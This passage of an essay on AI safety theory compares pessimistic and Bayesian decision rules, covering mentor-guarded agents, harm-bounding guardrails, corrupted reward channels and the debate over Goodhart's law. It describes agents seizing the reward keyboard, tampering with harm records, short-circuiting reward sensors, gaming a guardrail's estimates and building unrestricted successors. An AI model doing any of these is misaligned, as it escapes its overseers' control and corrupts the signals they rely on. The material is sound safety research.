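Then someone points out that tutoring may take pupils out of lessons that would have taught them more. Under this hypothesis both programmes do harm, so the department buys nothing. If the hypothesis is false, pupils lose the 8 or 10 points that A would have given them. The department's choice stays the same however improbable the third hypothesis is, because a plain worst case ignores probabilities. (Some philosophers defend worst-case rules on moral grounds, but here the rule is only a way of handling ignorance.)

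Checking the timetable might help. If every session takes place after school, the department can delete the third hypothesis and buy A. More test scores would not help, since all three hypotheses fit the scores the department already has.

Averaging over the hypotheses has the opposite weakness. With only the first two hypotheses, a department that maximizes the average gain buys the coached programme if it gives the learning hypothesis a probability above about 38%. With all three, it buys nothing only if it gives the third a probability above 80%.

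### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A usable rule has to leave out absurd hypotheses while keeping the dangerous ones. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use probability to draw the line. Their agent works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of world-models, possibly infinite, and gives each a prior probability. A world-model predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far.
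2. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it acts.
3. It takes the most probable models in order until together they hold more than a share β of the probability.
4. It looks for the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models.
5. It lets a mentor choose the next action if every plan has a worst case of zero, or if it draws a plausible model of the world and of the mentor in which the mentor would do better by more than a random margin.

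The mentor can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter assume that the list of world-models includes the true world, that a similar list of policies includes the mentor's, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive amount. A reward of zero therefore represents an outcome worse than any the agent has experienced.

Their main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, as long as a computer can check cheaply enough whether it has. Imagine a world-model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Let w be its prior probability. With probability at least

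1 − (1 − β)/w,

the agent is never the one that makes E happen for the first time.

In the proof, the imagined model and the true one make identical predictions until E happens, so no data before then can change the ratio of their probabilities. If β is high enough, the imagined model stays in the set. Any plan that leads straight to E then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either prefers another plan or calls the mentor. Nobody has to think of E in advance, because the list already contains a model of this kind for every such event.

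Lower bounds based on scatter failed when errors left no trace in the data. With pessimism over whole models, a hypothesis that the data cannot test protects the agent, because the data cannot remove it from the set. However, the set must be very large. If w is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, so pessimism does not limit it to copying the mentor.

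Their appendix applies the idea to an agent whose operator types in its reward at a keyboard. The reward is whatever someone types in one model, and how satisfied the operators are in another. Both models fit the record as long as nobody tampers with the keyboard. An agent that averages over the models may find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard once to learn which is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set expects little reward from seizing it, because the operators would not be satisfied and the second model therefore predicts a low reward. Ordinary lower bounds failed in this kind of case, although Cohen and Hutter present their argument as informal and ask for more rigour.

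The theorem covers only first occurrences. If the department has ordered practice papers before, the theorem doesn't cover another order, and a pessimistic agent that learned from the department may keep ordering them. The guarantee therefore excludes causal mistakes that the mentor already makes. The result about matching the mentor's reward doesn't rule out these mistakes either, because it applies to the reward the agent observes, which may be a flawed proxy.

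### Making the agent fear novelty

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar result without taking a minimum over models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It maximizes its average expected reward over all the models, and a mentor takes over whenever that expectation falls to −1 or below.

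If the agent assigns probability p to a permanent reward of −L, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The mentor therefore takes over once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, the mentor takes over at a 0.2% chance of disaster.

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize an event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2 to the power K + C, where C is a constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. Each extra bit of K doubles the L required. Their upper bound on the expected number of safety handovers is also proportional to L, so covering events that take 20 more bits to describe raises the bound about a million-fold. The agent also hands over at random, less and less often, to learn from its mentors. It performs nearly as well as the best mentor, or better, on all but a vanishing share of steps.

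The method inherits two problems from the earlier agent. No computer can run it exactly, and it treats good novelty like bad novelty. If an outcome would take more skill than any mentor has, the agent may never be allowed to reach it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a guarantee of high reward for an agent that can ask a mentor for help in environments where some mistakes are permanent. The guarantee relies on a measure of how similar two situations are, because exactly the same situation never comes up twice in the real world.

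### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the worst case more narrowly, to screen actions that another system proposes. A guardrail rejects any action whose probability of harm is too high under at least one plausible theory of the world.

The guardrail ranks theories by their current probability and keeps a theory if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If the true theory started with probability p and α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is never below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. The proof uses the fact that the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value.

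For example, if p is 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. Suppose the department's three hypotheses now have probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and only the third, displacement, predicts harm from programme A, with a probability of 90%. The guardrail keeps all three hypotheses and rejects A at any threshold below 90%, even though the probability-weighted average estimate of harm is only 0.9%.

When observations are independent draws from one fixed source, a simpler bound works. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm does not understate the true risk. However, the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

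Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten options with unknown average rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent with α close to 1. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the theories. So the guaranteed version was too cautious to be of much use even with only 1,024 possible theories.

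The paper also considers a harm record that someone could tamper with. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and a rival predicts when the record shows harm. While the record is accurate, the data cannot distinguish the theories, so with a small enough α the guardrail probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. If an attempt succeeds, the false record becomes evidence for the rival theory, which is wrong.

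In practice, a neural network would have to estimate these bounds, and the system proposing actions might learn which actions are more harmful than the network estimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. It is adversarial Goodhart again, with the estimated bound as the proxy.

Two years later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) returned to averaging. It proposes training a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data. The training data would record most statements as claims, so a provider's report would appear as "the provider reported a gain of 18 points" rather than as a fact about pupils. A guardrail then compares the predicted odds of harm from giving an answer with the odds from withholding it. If answering looks too much worse, the guardrail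 withholds the answer, which can trigger a safe fallback.

They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare among those that fit equally well and training does not happen to favour them. But the proof measures danger using the posterior's probabilities, and leaves open whether the data contain enough information for those probabilities to reflect a given hazard.

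### When true and corrupted rewards look the same

All these guarantees need a prior that rules out many possibilities. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows what happens when the prior rules out none. In its setting, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only a reading of it, which may be corrupt. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

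Suppose every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible. Then each world has a mirror image in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r instead, and a different corruption produces the same observed rewards. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its average true rewards in the two add up to 1. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the worst-case loss of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Pessimism cannot help, because every state might be worth nothing, so all options have the same worst case.

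They then add assumptions that make the problem easier. Some states are known to be free of corruption, at most q of the others are corrupt, good states are common, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even so, an agent that maximizes its expected *true* reward can do nearly as badly as possible. With ten risky states, its average loss can reach 0.9. It can't discover which readings are corrupt, so it settles in the state that is best according to its prior, which may be corrupt.

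Here a worst-case rule can do better than averaging if it can spread its choices. Suppose ten states all show a reading of 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. Any single state could be worth zero, but an agent that divides its time equally among the ten is guaranteed an average of at least 0.8. Everitt and colleagues get partial protection in a similar way from quantilization, which works best when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

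A better solution is to check each state's reward from other states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation to check a corrupt reading against. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be free of corruption, or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If q is 2, five observations are enough, because at least three must be correct and therefore agree. The department could apply this by having five schools retest a provider's pupils, if it knows that the provider can influence at most two of the schools. The method depends on that limit, and the test results can't establish it.

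### Does correct uncertainty already defeat Goodhart's law?

Some writers have argued that a chooser with the right beliefs doesn't need to optimize for the worst case. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant argued that Bayesian estimates overcome regressional Goodhart. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, went further, arguing that no Goodhart problem remains if an AI system properly accounts for all our uncertainty about the goal.

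In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski disputes Armstrong's claim and withdraws the earlier one. He asks why a weighted average of roughly right goals would be safe to optimize if optimizing a single such goal is dangerous. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimization, but it is still only roughly right.

Demski's main objection concerns realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. An agent is a small part of the world and cannot hold a complete description of it, so its prior may leave out the truth. If it does, Bayesian updating may not correct even a consistent bias. Demski would rather require calibration, meaning that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically moving high ones down or low ones up. Calibration would do much to solve the regressional variant, but it would not solve the extremal one, because the agent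 has too few chances to correct its estimates of extreme cases.

Even if the prior includes the truth, averaging can favour an option that does badly under the true hypothesis. On Demski's rough analysis, the true goal needs a weight above one half before it is sure to influence the choice. In the department's example, even more than half is not enough. With 60% on the coaching hypothesis and 40% on the learning hypothesis, the coached programme still wins, averaging 9.0 points against 8.8 for A, because its predicted score under the learning hypothesis is so high.

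In his reply, Armstrong accepts that the truth must be in the set. He proposes defining human preferences as the output of a stated procedure, applied to observations of people under stated assumptions. A large enough set then contains the right answer by definition. He points out that the argument about weights depends on the assumption that value grows roughly in proportion to resources. If the true goal collapses when any one ingredient is missing, an optimizer has more reason to preserve every ingredient.

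*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) develops this point with a robot that earns rewards either on a left-hand square or on a right-hand one. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the left and can never learn which square is correct. To maximize its average reward across the two hypotheses, it stays on the left forever. Someone who cared only about the right-hand square would have accepted this policy before knowing which side would be more probable, even though the result looks like Goodhart's law. If each further turn on the same square is worth slightly less, the robot keeps visiting both. A third square that gives a reward of 0.7 if the left is correct and 0.5 if the right is correct also beats both original squares, with an average of 0.60 against 0.501 for the left.

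Armstrong concludes that we needn't worry too much about Goodhart effects if our prior gives the ideal goal enough weight and we put the candidate goals on comparable scales and allow for diminishing returns. He thinks giving the ideal goal enough weight is the hardest part, because ideal goals are complicated and priors tend to favour simple ones. Using comparable scales would change the department's choice. If the best option under each hypothesis counts as 1 and buying nothing as 0, A averages 0.82 and the coached programme 0.63. But rescaling suits uncertainty about what to value, and the department's hypotheses are about facts. Rescaling them discards the information that more is at stake under one than the other.

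Demski leaves the causal variant aside, but a commenter on his post suggests that mixing several measures of a goal could help with it. An action that affects the real cause of the goal should raise most of the measures, while gaming one measure raises only that one. Real learning, for example, would show in the coached test, a later exam and teachers' judgements, so mixing the three makes drilling for the coached test less attractive. A second commenter replies that uncertainty between two goals creates no general pressure to satisfy both. The suggestion therefore depends on having at least one measure that gaming alone cannot raise.

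The two sides agree on much of the mathematics. Armstrong thinks people could construct a prior that gives the truth enough weight, whereas Demski expects any prior that a limited agent can use to be wrong somewhere. The *AISC team report* doubts that adding another layer of uncertainty about the prior would help, because the agent should already have put everything it knows into the prior itself.

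### What makes a default safe

Pessimism requires less of a prior than averaging does, because a dangerous hypothesis only has to be in the set, and its exact probability doesn't affect the choice. But a set wide enough to cover all four variants will often include, for every action, a hypothesis under which that action turns out badly. The chooser then needs either a safe fallback or knowledge that rules some hypotheses out, such as the department's timetable or the limit on corrupt test centres.

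The default has to be safe under every hypothesis in the set. Suppose the department adds a fourth hypothesis, under which pupils fall behind and lose 4 points without tutoring, gain 6 with A and gain 1 with the coached programme. The worst cases are now −2 for A, −5 for the coached programme and −4 for buying nothing, so the department buys A again, though it has learned nothing good about A and has only thought of a way buying nothing could go wrong.

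A mentor is a more flexible default, but its record when acting alone may not show how safe it will be when it takes over from an agent. In Cohen and Hutter's coin example, the event of interest is an observer becoming 99% certain that the coin is biased. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually if the agent chooses heads too often. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the last step to the mentor, whose ordinary flip then makes the observer 99% certain. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same difficulty for mentors in general, and add that the agent might build a successor without its restrictions, which a mentor could be unable to stop.
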